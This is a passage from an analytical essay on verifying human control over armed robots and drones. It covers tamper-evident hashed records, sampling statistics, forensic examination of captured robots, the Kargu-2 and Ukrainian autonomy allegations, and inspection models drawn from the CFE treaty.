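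Suppose that in April the army learns the figure was a farmer and replaces six seconds of the video with footage of an armed man. The altered file's hash doesn't match the one inspectors copied in March, so the treaty body knows the file isn't the original record, but not what changed. A damaged disk would also cause a mismatch, so an honest army would need to keep several copies of the record.

A better way of hashing would limit this problem. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed one so that North Korea could commit itself to a full list of its nuclear sites and then reveal them one at a time. It uses a *Merkle tree*, which joins the hashes of separate parts in pairs until only one hash is left. If an engagement record has four parts, *a* to *d*, the glass box would store

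*H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) )*

To prove that *d* belongs to the record, the army hands over *d*, *H(c)* and *H(H(a), H(b))*, and the treaty body calculates the remaining hashes. Anyone can then check *d* even if *a* is damaged. The army could also show the film of the operator's hands without showing the map on the screen. In the North Korean design, the state adds a random number to the data before hashing. Without that number, someone could discover a short entry, such as an operator's name, by hashing every name on a list.

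A missing console code is more serious. Suppose the robot's glass box shows a shot at 06:14:28.05 but holds no code from any console. The robot may have fired by itself, or the link may have failed in the three seconds after the shot, before the code arrived. If the console's glass box holds a code for 06:14:27.80, a lost link is the likely explanation. If it holds no code either, there is no evidence that anyone gave an order.

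Finally, suppose the robot's glass box records the shot at 06:14:27.10, seven tenths of a second before the order. If the two boxes' clocks match, the order cannot have caused the shot. But an ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose more than a second a day, which is enough to explain the gap. The boxes would have to synchronise their clocks often, and preferably not by satellite navigation alone, because armies routinely jam it.

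The rule that the order must come before the shot also needs a maximum time between the two, which neither version of the proposal gives. An order at 06:02 satisfies the rule for a shot at 06:14, but in those twelve minutes the robot could have found a target that the operator never saw.

### How many records to request

The treaty body could not examine every attack in a large war, but it would not need to. If a fraction *f* of attacks breaks the rule, a record drawn at random is innocent with probability *1 − f*, and *n* such records are all innocent with probability *(1 − f)ⁿ*. The chance of drawing at least one violation therefore has the same form as the chance of finding an altered device:

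*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If *f* is 1 per cent, 300 records give a chance of about 95 per cent. The number of attacks in the war hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. At a guess of half a day per record, one analyst would need 150 working days to check 300 records, which a small office could manage. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a similar scheme for AI chips, in which the chip stores hashes of its memory and the owner reveals the contents at an audit. It warns that such audits might take skilled engineers a lot of time if someone has designed the data to hide a violation.

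Rare violations are much harder to find. If *f* is 0.1 per cent, the same 300 records give a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the treaty body would need about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent. If an army switched on its autonomous mode for a single day, for 20 attacks out of 10,000, a sample of 300 would more likely than not miss all 20, even if those attacks decided a battle.

To find such rare violations, the treaty body would have to rely on requests about particular attacks. Altmann mentions two grounds for suspicion: a reaction that seems too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could control.

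The arithmetic assumes that every attack is on the list from which the treaty body draws, and that whoever examines the record of a violation will recognise the violation. If analysts recognise only a share *v* of the violations they see, the chance of finding at least one falls to *1 − (1 − fv)ⁿ*. With *f* at 1 per cent and *v* at 20 per cent, drawing 300 records gives a chance of about 45 per cent instead of 95. Drawing more records doesn't help if *v* is zero because the army's forgeries are perfect, or if the army keeps its violations off the list.

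### Attacks that never reach the list

A robot without a glass box leaves no code for anyone to copy. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body, but some weapon mounts also fit supply robots, so a unit could arm an unregistered vehicle.

Altmann proposes mostly traditional remedies. States would exchange information about their types of weapon and accept visits to bases and observers at manoeuvres, and the treaty body would collect witness accounts and search the internet. Building on the escrow that Philippe and colleagues designed, an army could also commit in advance to a hidden list of the serial numbers of all its armed robots. If the enemy captured one, the treaty body could ask the army to prove whether it was on the list.

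An armed robot without a glass box would break the treaty whatever its software did, and anyone who opened the robot could see that the box was missing. A missing box is far easier to establish than autonomy. But somebody has to capture the robot first, and Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that military drones may self-destruct to keep investigators out. Ground robots could do the same.

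The enemy often destroys the evidence. Most armed robots at the Ukrainian front reportedly last about a day, so inspectors who come every few weeks would find few of their glass boxes. Losing a box does limited harm if a person ordered the attack, because the console still holds the attack's record and code. But if the robot fired by itself, the console may hold nothing. The only evidence of the shot would then have been in the destroyed box, and the violation might never reach the list of attacks.

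Altmann has a partial reply, which he devised for weapons that blow themselves up in an attack. Such a weapon would send its data to the control station just before the attack, and the control station would calculate and store both hashes. Robots with guns could do something similar after every burst. But the army would then hold all the evidence, and the treaty body would lose the independent check that a box on the weapon provides. The method would not help against a robot that deliberately sends nothing. Altmann does not discuss robots that the enemy destroys, and he says that the rules for self-destructing weapons still need work.

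### Staged and synthetic footage

An army that wants to deceive the treaty body would forge the record before hashing it. The simplest forgery needs no special technology. The software chooses the targets, and a soldier at the console presses fire whenever a light comes on, which produces genuine film of the soldier's hands.

An army could also generate the film with software instead of using a soldier. In 2013 this would have taken specialists a long time. Software can now quickly produce convincing video of a pair of hands, and a fixed camera pointed at a console makes the task easier. The film would have to match the picture on the screen and be ready when the console closes its record, three seconds after the shot in the example above. That deadline makes forgery harder, but an army could film or generate the hands in advance and add the screen at the last moment.

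Philippe and colleagues include a fresh number from the inspectors in each hash, much as in remote attestation. A treaty body could send every console a new number each morning. This would stop an army from computing the hashes months ahead, but the army could still hash last month's film with today's number.

*Hearsay* (2026), a study of the logs that AI agent software keeps of its own actions, argues that outsiders can check a record without trusting the system only if they can compare it with something the system did not write. A chain of hashes that the system signs over its own record does not meet this test. The glass box on the robot largely meets it, provided that the treaty body makes the box and that the box detects the shot with its own sensor. The evidence of a human order falls well short because the army owns the camera, the console and the identity keys. *AI Researchers Must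 Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* observes that established arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently.

Moving the fire button into the console's glass box would let the treaty body's own device record the press. To cheat, the army would then need a finger or a small motor to press the button, rather than a line of code. Inspectors might notice a motor on a surprise visit, but they would not be there during most attacks.

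Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that their evidence would be hard to forge. Altmann wrote in 2024 that cheating and the countermeasures against it still need systematic study. Neither explains specifically how to deal with synthetic video.

### The operator who approves without judging

Suppose nobody forges anything. The robot's software finds a figure, labels it an enemy soldier and asks for approval, and the operator presses fire within a second because the software is usually right. The record is genuine, the hashes match and the times are in order, even though the human decision was only nominal.

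The scheme can't easily distinguish real control from an operator approving the software's suggestions without thinking. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt a scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top, a person selects the target and starts the attack. One step down, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. Below that, the program selects the target and a person has to approve it. In all three cases, the record shows a press of the fire button. The video would usually show whether the software had suggested the target, but not whether the operator had thought about the suggestion.

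People who work with a generally reliable machine tend to accept its suggestions too readily, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, covers record-keeping and human oversight in separate articles and mentions automation bias under oversight. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on audit records for AI, concludes that logs can support oversight but do not amount to it.

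The times do offer some evidence. If one operator supervises 12 robots and each asks for approval every five minutes, the operator faces 144 requests an hour and has 25 seconds for each. The treaty body could use the codes alone to spot a console that approved 1,000 attacks in an hour. A treaty could also set a minimum time between when a target appears and when the robot fires, but software could easily delay each shot until the minimum had passed. An experienced operator may also judge a clear case correctly in two seconds, while a tired one may stare at the screen for 20 seconds without assessing the target.

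Gubrud and Altmann anticipated part of this objection. They criticised the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive for not making clear whether an operator "selects" a target by moving a cursor onto it or merely by saying "Go". They proposed that the operator select the target with one unmistakable action wherever there is any ambiguity, and start the attack with another. The commander would also need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or processed data, and would otherwise have to hold fire.

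Taken literally, that last requirement would forbid the software that outlines people for the operator, and perhaps even video compression, so few armies would accept it. A weaker version would be more realistic but would again allow automation bias. The requirement for two actions is more practical, although an operator can still perform both without thinking.

Governments also have not agreed on the rule that the records would be checked against. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists questions that the chair of the Geneva talks asked in 2025. One was whether people may exercise control indirectly, for instance before a weapon autonomously selects and engages its target. If a treaty allowed this, one recorded approval might cover many attacks, leaving the scheme with very little to check.

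### When the link fails

Under remote operation, a robot that has lost its link cannot receive an order and should not fire, so a shot during a long break in the link is strong evidence of a violation or a fault. Short breaks are harder to judge. In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the console sends its code after the attack, so jamming in those few seconds leaves a legitimate shot without a code in the robot's box. If jamming interrupted one attack in 20 at that point, an army with 10,000 attacks would have 500 such gaps, and a few dozen autonomous attacks would not stand out among them. The console's glass box would explain the gaps caused by jamming, but only if it survived and the treaty body could get its codes.

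The console could instead hash the video and send the resulting code with the order to fire. Twenty seconds of compressed video at five megabits a second come to 12.5 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can hash most of that while the video is still arriving. When the operator presses fire, the console would need only a few more milliseconds to finish the hash. A second hash could cover the seconds after the press. If the robot could not fire without first storing the initial code, a lost link could no longer explain a missing code. This requirement would mean that the scheme could block firing as well as record it, much like a firing controller that requires a signed order. Armies would have to accept that a faulty glass box could prevent a gun from firing.

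### Refusal during a war

Altmann regards political will as the main problem. He argues that the technology is cheap and familiar, because armies already record their remote attacks and would only have to add the hashes, the glass boxes and a way to read them out. He considers the extra cost negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons. This argument is more convincing for a large drone than for a ground robot that may last only a day, but cost probably wouldn't prevent an agreement.

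A government at war has better reasons to refuse. Inspectors would have to visit command posts that the enemy is trying to find and bomb. Downloads from a national server would avoid those visits, but the inspectors could not then check the boxes. The original records are more sensitive. Altmann would wait until they no longer affect the fighting, but the full-scale war in Ukraine has lasted more than four years and much of the front moves slowly. A video from last year could still show the enemy how well the camera works at night or where a robot usually hides.

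An army might be less likely to refuse a check if it had to reveal less. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that hidden data satisfy a rule without revealing the data. An army could use one to prove that the order came less than two seconds before the shot and that a registered key was present, without releasing the video. The proof would cover only the data, so a forged record that satisfied the rule would also pass.

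If an army still refuses to release its records, the codes retain some value, because the army cannot alter the records undetected and a court or a later government could open them after the war. A treaty could also count refusal as a violation, but then an honest army would sometimes have to either reveal its secrets or damage its reputation. Altmann admits that nobody knows whether states will agree to release their records. He argues that they would if they understood a ban to be in their own interest, but the scheme does nothing to ensure this.

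Gubrud claims that the scheme could rigorously check suspected cases and that this should be enough to deter violations. The delay makes deterrence doubtful in a large war. A record that arrives after a year is too late by Nitze's standard if the autonomous mode decided the war in a month. Deterrence is more plausible in a long conflict or between wars, when a state that cheats has to face the consequences.

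### No public trial so far

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a prototype or trial of the scheme, more than 13 years after Gubrud and Altmann described it as a "conceptual sketch". In 2024, Altmann still listed development, testing and the study of cheating as future work. An army may have tried something similar in private, since secure records would also help its own investigations.

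Most of the cryptography is ready. Engineers have used tamper-evident logs for years, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* notes. Rivals who distrust each other's standards could have the glass box store results from two hash functions, such as the American SHA-256 and a Russian one. A forger would then have to defeat both at once. The physical parts are untested. The box has to survive recoil, mud and shelling, detect every shot, keep accurate time under jamming and show whether a mechanic has opened it.

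Altmann suggests starting with simulations, which computer scientists could do without help from any army. Hardware tests would need governments, and he points to exercises such as the UK–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries rehearsed inspecting the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. He also thinks states could use sealed records before any treaty exists. A trusted intermediary would hold the codes and confirm, when asked, that a released video is the one the army recorded at the time. An army accused of letting a robot shoot surrendering soldiers could then publish its video, and its accusers could at least check whether it had been edited since.

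## The view that outsiders can judge from battlefield evidence

Sealed records are useful only if the army agrees to keep them and later releases them. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, proposes a check that does not depend on the army's cooperation. In a 2025 essay, he argues that investigators should work out after an attack whether a person controlled the weapon, using witness accounts, sensor data, the weapon's remains, and what the army's own officers said and wrote. The essay draws on *Sherlock Drone*, a longer RUSI Journal article by Kallenborn and Plichta that presents drone forensics (examining drones for evidence) as a method for police and armies as well as for global security.

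Kallenborn looks at use because production reveals little. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons require special materials, equipment and skills, so inspectors can look for those. A simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming, and hobbyists have built paintball guns that find and shoot people by themselves. He doesn't expect his approach to deter every violation, but thinks it could discourage the worst ones. He writes mainly about aerial drones, and some of his evidence is weaker for ground robots.

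### How much a clue is worth

A clue is strong if it is common when software chose the target and rare when a person did. Investigators can express this with odds:

*odds after = odds before × P(clue if autonomous) / P(clue if remote)*

Suppose investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a robot attacked by itself, which is odds of 1 to 9. They open the wreck and find an AI chip. If 95 per cent of robots that attack by themselves have such a chip, but so do 60 per cent of remotely operated ones, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.6 and the probability rises only to 15 per cent. Suppose instead they find that the robot has no receiver for commands. If 20 per cent of robots that attack by themselves lack a receiver, and investigators wrongly conclude that one in a thousand remotely operated robots lacks one, perhaps because an explosion tore it off, the odds rise 200-fold and the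 probability rises to about 96 per cent.

These figures are invented, but Kallenborn judges the two clues similarly. He calls a missing receiver strong evidence that a weapon operated autonomously, and an AI chip inconclusive. He also thinks the lack of an AI chip would be strong evidence that a weapon has no autonomous capability. That inference seems too strong for a gun covering an empty road, since cheap, ordinary chips can also detect people.

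Checking for a missing receiver is almost useless for detecting dormant autonomy, because a robot whose autonomous mode is normally off has a receiver through which its crew normally fires it by remote command. Even a robot without a receiver may not have chosen its own target, since someone could have sent it to explode at fixed coordinates. Investigators also have to look for more than an antenna, because some drones in Ukraine receive commands through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them.

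### Reactions too fast for a person

Armies want autonomous weapons partly because computers react faster than people, and Kallenborn suggests that sensors might pick up the difference. For a remotely operated robot, the shortest possible reaction time with a human operator is fairly easy to estimate. The video might take 0.2 seconds to reach the console, the operator at least 0.4 seconds to recognise a soldier and press fire, and the command 0.1 seconds to reach the gun and pull the trigger. If a robot fires 0.3 seconds after a soldier steps out from behind a wall, its operator can't have been reacting to what the robot's camera showed.

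But the operator may have used an overhead drone to watch the soldier approach the corner, and fired early. If this happened in one case out of five and the cases were independent, the chance of five such shots in a row would be only 1 in 3,125. The cases wouldn't be independent if the same drone was overhead each time.

Measuring the delay is also difficult. A soldier's helmet camera may record the sound of the shot but not the muzzle flash. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if investigators misjudge the robot's distance by 100 metres, their estimate is wrong by about 0.3 seconds, which is as long as the delay itself.

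Aim assistance can produce a false alarm even when the measurement is perfect. With the SMASH rifle sight, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, a soldier marks a target and holds the trigger, and the sight releases the shot when it calculates that the bullet will hit. A robot with a similar aid could fire a few hundredths of a second after its target came back into view, even though a person had chosen that target.

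An army that expected such measurements could also program its robots to wait half a second. The delay would give up some of the speed that makes autonomy attractive against missiles or fast drones, but it would matter very little for a machine gun covering a road.

### More robots than operators, and robots without a link

If hundreds of drones attack together, it is unlikely that each has its own operator. They could still be following preprogrammed routes, a kind of autonomy that Kallenborn acknowledges has not particularly worried arms controllers. He suggests looking at how the group responds to events. If the trucks they were sent to attack drive away, drones on fixed routes will continue towards the empty field, whereas drones that choose their own targets may follow the trucks.

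Battlefield evidence is weak for ground robots at present because attacks are too small. An army could find an operator for each of the 28 vehicles in the October assault, or let software drive all of them while a few people fired the weapons. If 28 guns hit 28 different moving soldiers within two seconds, that would be more suspicious, but investigators would still need to know how many people were at the consoles.

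Firing after the link fails is more informative, and the opposing army is in a good position to notice it. Its jamming crews know which frequencies they blocked and when. If a robot shoots at a soldier who came into view ten minutes after the jamming began, either an order reached it over another link or it fired without an order. The army could also raise a dummy during the jamming and see whether the robot shoots at it.

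The evidence can show that the machine chose its target only if the soldier appeared after the link failed, because an operator can choose a target first and leave the rest to the computer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that drones without a constant live link have become fairly common in Ukraine. In 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* (2026), Major Danylo Polozhukho of a Ukrainian drone regiment says his unit's systems lock on to targets, track them and steer themselves over the last few metres. He says the unit does not use drones that choose their own targets.

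Such a drone would look fully autonomous to the soldier it is chasing. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, Russian sources have claimed that Ukraine's newer attack drones have "combat AI", citing signs that they guide themselves by the outlines of faces. Even if the drones do this, it would also fit a drone whose operator had picked the soldier a few seconds earlier.

### Taking a captured robot apart

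Both sides in Ukraine lose enormous numbers of drones, which Kallenborn sees as an opportunity for investigators. Ground robots may leave better evidence than aircraft, because a robot with a flat battery or a broken wheel stops instead of crashing. Unlike an attack drone, a robot with a gun also doesn't have to blow itself up to hit its target.

Mistry and Sanghvi (2021), in *Drone forensics*, explain that a drone's storage and logs can reveal its route, its launch and landing points, its pictures and video, and who controlled it. For an armed ground robot, an examination might go like this:

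1. Investigators check for explosives, then shield the robot from radio signals so that its owner can't order it to erase itself. They keep the power on if they can, because the working memory may hold the key to encrypted data and loses it without power.
2. They trace the wires from the trigger actuator back to every part that can send it a current.
3. They copy the storage chips and work on the copies.
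4. They compare the times in the log with videos from the attack, witness accounts and jamming records.
5. They read the firing software and look for any path to the trigger that needs no order.

The best evidence would be a log in which the software detects a target and the trigger then receives a current, with no human order in between. The case would be very strong if the software also contained a rule that allowed firing without an order. The rule alone would show only that the robot could fire by itself.

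Even a log that contains an order does not prove that a human gave it, since software at the console might have sent it. *Drone Forensics*, from JAPCC, NATO's air power centre in Germany, advises investigators to analyse every component of an uncrewed system, including the remote controller. But they will seldom have a ground robot's console, because it stays far behind the front.

Encryption may stop the examination before any of this. Investigators often have reference copies of the software for popular commercial drones and know the parts, but Kallenborn points out that no such copies are available for military drones. Ukrainian ground robots come from many makers and change often, so what investigators learn from one wreck may not apply to the next. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023) calls drone forensics "relatively unexplored", and JAPCC warns that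 one-off and heavily modified drones are harder to examine.

A robot that outsiders examine has usually been captured by the enemy, who may want to prove a violation. A captor could load software that fires without orders and then invite journalists to film it. If the robot accepts only software signed by its maker, investigators can check the signature, which the captor could not forge. The robot's logs may lack this protection. The evidence would be stronger if neutral experts collected the robot, or if robots captured by different units at different times all contained the same signed software.

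### Orders, manuals and training

An intercepted order such as "switch to automatic at midnight" could be stronger evidence than anything in a robot's wreckage, and it could apply to a whole unit. Kallenborn includes such intercepts in the supporting evidence that states may collect. But an intelligence service may refuse to publish a recording that reveals which radios it can hear, and a government that distrusts the service may suspect that the recording is fake.

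Doctrine and training are also relevant, because soldiers need instructions and practice to use a new mode well. A manual that told crews when to enable autonomous targeting would be good evidence that the mode existed, but not that anyone used it on a given occasion. Failing to find such a manual proves little if the army is secretive. Kallenborn treats doctrine and training as context that makes an allegation more or less plausible.

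He does not rank all these clues. Ordered by how hard it is to find an innocent explanation for them, they would come out roughly like this:

| Evidence about one attack | Other possible explanations | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic log shows a shot with no order | A fault | Very strong |
| Robot has no way to receive commands | Damage, or fixed coordinates | Strong, but not found in robots with both modes |
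| Intercepted order to enable the mode | Forgery, or misunderstood jargon | Strong if authentic |
| Robot fires at a new target during long jamming | Another link, or a fault | Fairly strong |
| Robot repeatedly reacts faster than a person could | View from overhead, or aim assistance | Moderate |
| More simultaneous attacks than likely operators | Preplanned routes, or unseen operators | Weak to moderate |
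| Manuals and training for an autonomous mode | The mode was off that day | Weak |
| AI chip | Help for the operator | Very weak |

Several moderate clues can add up to a strong case if they are independent. For example, fast reactions and firing under jamming would be hard to explain together, because aim assistance accounts for only the first. Finding an AI chip would add almost nothing to either clue.

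### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack rests on much weaker evidence. It concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives at its target and explodes. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that in 2020 forces of the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, had driven back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The Panel wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...".

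The first sentence uses "or", so it would be true even if the larger, remotely piloted drones made every attack on the retreating troops. The second describes what the weapons could do without a link, but doesn't say that the link was off. The Panel gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out that the Panel had not specified whether anyone died.

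Some readers took the next paragraph as evidence of deaths, because the Panel wrote there that "these suffered significant casualties". Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from the technology site The Verge that applies this phrase to Haftar's forces. In the Panel's text, "these" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, so the casualties were vehicles armed with missiles and guns, and perhaps their crews.

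The UN Panel of Experts on Libya documented one arms shipment far more thoroughly than it documented the Kargu-2 drone. To show that the cargo ship *Bana* had carried arms to Tripoli, the Panel compared gaps in the ship's tracking signal with its speed, and obtained a fuel receipt from the port, photographs of howitzers on board and written testimony from three crew members. It had a list of 12 warning signs for such ships and required several before it reported a violation. The annex on the drone is a one-page infographic, and a single footnote covers the whole section that contains the Kargu-2 passage. That footnote lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published analyses, social media and the Panel's own analysis.

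The difference is understandable because the Panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. For that purpose, it mattered that the drone was in Libya, not who chose its targets.

Turkey's replies did not settle the matter. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM, the state-owned maker, denied that the drone could strike autonomously. Yet STM had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against vehicles and people, according to the article that Rešlová reprints. Kallenborn recounts that İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish weapons could have the technology.

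Later assessments were mostly cautious. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, notes that the Panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed people. In the article that Rešlová reprints, Kallenborn said the Panel "heavily implies" that machine learning chose targets. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, replied that the drone could be used autonomously but "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range rockets were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute a death to any one weapon.

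Kallenborn conceded in 2021 that a "Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". His later essay relies on cases where evidence such as speed, numbers or recovered parts can distinguish the two. No such evidence from Libya is public.

### Reports from Ukraine

A similar allegation arose in Ukraine over the Russian KYB-BLA, another drone that explodes on its target. Peace News' *It’s time to stop the drift towards ‘Killer Robots’* reports that the drone can operate autonomously or under human control, and that no evidence showed which mode Russia had used.

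The most specific claim came in June 2026 from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. New Scientist reported it in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (dated 10 June by the Oxford Internet Institute, 2026). Kokhanovskyy said that a Ukrainian unit near Chasiv Yar had launched ten quadcopters towards Russian positions in 2024. According to HuffPost Greece, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which an AI model searched for and attacked targets. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video," he said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

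The evidence for the deaths came from ordinary piloted drones that the unit sent to look at the area afterwards. Kokhanovskyy, who did not supervise the test, described the result as a couple of soldiers and one truck. Nobody has published a recording of the attack, and other weapons might have killed the soldiers, since that part of the front was heavily contested. Kokhanovskyy's company supplied the technology, so he has a commercial reason to say that it worked, but he was also describing something that Ukrainian rules prohibit. Small Wars Journal reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the test.

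If the account is true, the public heard of the attack about two years later, and only because a supplier talked about it. Russian investigators may have suspected something earlier, but they would not have learned much from the wreckage of ten exploded quadcopters. Small Wars Journal adds that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video.

No public investigation of a captured armed ground robot appears to have examined who ordered its shots. The wrecks from the October assault might allow such an investigation if Russian troops have recovered any, but outsiders would have to decide how far to trust the troops' findings.

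### From one attack to a whole fleet

In a good case, battlefield evidence could show beyond reasonable doubt that no operator ordered a particular shot. Investigators would still have to decide whether the cause was a fault, a local commander or government policy. Finding the same signed software in robots from several units would point towards policy. Governments could impose sanctions with weaker evidence than a court would need to convict.

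Clean results are much less informative. Suppose investigators take apart 60 captured robots and find no autonomous mode in any of them. If the 60 were a random sample, investigators could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the fleet had the mode. In a fleet of 5,000, about 240 robots could still have it. But captured robots aren't a random sample, because an army can keep the robots that have the mode away from places where they might be captured, or install charges that destroy the computer only in those robots.

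Even a perfect sample would not reveal a withheld patch. Nor would watching the robots fight, because without the patch they react at human speed, stop firing when the link fails and leave logs of genuine orders.

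## The view that limits should cover what can be seen and counted

An inspector can see a machine gun on a vehicle that has no room for a driver, but can't see a software patch that has been withheld. Some proposals therefore limit the hardware instead. One would ban or cap armed uncrewed vehicles, whether a person or software fires their weapons. Another would try to stop anyone from making such weapons in large numbers. If either worked, dormant autonomy would matter less, because a patch can do harm only if there are armed robots to install it on.

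### Banning the vehicle

Gubrud and Altmann wrote that a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be "straightforward to verify", mainly through inspections of military sites. Most such vehicles have no room for a crew, so inspectors could easily tell them from crewed ones. Altmann later added that the ability to carry weapons is visible from the outside, in bomb bays, attachment points under the wings, or machine guns.

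An armed robot differs from a tank in having no seats and from a supply robot in having a gun. The gun is the less reliable sign because a crew can remove it. An inspector who found 300 supply robots in one shed would learn little if the next shed held 300 gun mounts, so a ban would have to cover the mounts too. But many crewed armoured vehicles, which would stay legal, carry a similar mount that a soldier operates from inside. A state could keep its mounts on those vehicles and move the mounts to robots in a crisis. A tank with a remote-control kit still has seats, so a check for missing crew space would not detect it.

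### How inspectors counted tanks in Europe

Altmann's model for such inspections is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the countries of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles and 20,000 artillery pieces between the Atlantic and the Urals, and it also limited combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The treaty defined these weapons by features an inspector could measure. A battle tank, for example, weighed at least 16.5 tonnes empty and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn through a full circle.

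An inspection went roughly like this:

1. Each state gave the others a yearly list of its units, their locations and the number of weapons each one held.
2. Another state announced an inspection at least 36 hours before its team of up to nine people arrived.
3. Only after arriving did the team name the site it wanted to see. The host could not refuse, and had nine hours to get the team there.
4. The inspectors counted the weapons and compared the total with the list. They could look inside buildings with entrances more than two metres wide, since a tank does not fit through a smaller one.
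5. If a state suspected that there were weapons away from the listed sites, it could ask to search an area of up to 65 square kilometres. The host could refuse this request.

States destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons under the treaty. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of others east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply, but Western governments noticed the move.

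The Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, is a political commitment among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It sets no numerical limits. Members exchange data on their forces every year, announce large exercises 42 days ahead, invite observers to the largest ones and accept a few inspections a year. According to Altmann, they also provide photographs of each type of major weapon, along with the gun calibre and unladen weight of tanks and similar vehicles. He would add the size of remotely controlled weapons to that list.

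Neither arrangement works as it once did. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty as well. Altmann called it defunct in April 2024. He described the Vienna Document as still valid, but Russia had stopped sending its yearly data in 2023, so the exchange continued mostly among countries that were not worried about each other. The CFE treaty collapsed over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova and the enlargement of NATO, even though the counting had gone well.

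Ground robots would also be harder to count than tanks. The Konyk One, a Ukrainian supply robot, weighs 460 kilograms (Adamowski, 2026, *Ukrainian ground robot maker doubles production, eyes ventures with foreign partners*), less than 3 per cent of the minimum weight for a battle tank. It could leave a depot in a van during the nine hours before inspectors arrived, or sit behind a door narrower than those inspectors may open. Inspections would need shorter notice and access to much smaller rooms, where armies also keep many other secrets.

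### Why a full ban may come too late

Altmann wrote of a full ban that "this train has left the station". Around 40 countries already had armed drones at the time, and around 30 were producing or developing them.

His figures concern aircraft. Armed ground robots were much rarer in 2024, so a ban on them alone might still have been possible then, but it looks less likely now. Mukhina (2026) reports in *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications* that Ukraine's procurement agency is buying both strike and supply robots by tender. President Zelenskyy has praised a 2025 operation in which a Ukrainian unit captured a fortified Russian position using only aerial drones and ground robots, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it is unlikely to give up such machines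 while Russia is still attacking.

A full ban would also forbid a robot that fires only when a person orders it to, which is the kind states say they have. People who object mainly to machines deciding whom to kill might find this excessive, but those who think nobody can check the software might accept it to get a rule that inspectors can enforce.

Armies would have to give up less under a cap. Suppose each side could hold 1,000 armed ground robots. In peacetime, robot number 1,001 would break the rule whatever its software did, and an inspector could prove it by counting. The cap would restrain armies much less in a war, because they could replace the robots they lost. An army that lost and replaced 50 a day would never hold more than 1,000, but would go through more than 18,000 in a year. A treaty would have to limit production to restrain that army.

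### The argument about mass production

The best-known advocates of limiting large arsenals are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia. Tegmark's *Wallace defends AI weapons* (2015) recounts their joint reply that year to a former US Army officer who thought a ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic. A common objection is that a ban would disarm only those who obey it, since anyone with some skill could still build the weapons.

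In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell replies that a ban does not have to stop everyone. He says that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, yet nobody mass-produces the weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that keeping large quantities off the market "has a huge impact". He adds that people who make only a few dozen armed drones may as well pilot them, and that they need autonomy only when they have tens of thousands, too many for human pilots.

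He developed the point in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*. Building a prototype is already feasible, so the remaining barrier is mass production. No intelligence service could find everyone who makes a small number of drones, but a ban would stop companies from producing swarms openly. Inspectors like those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could then look for secret mass production.

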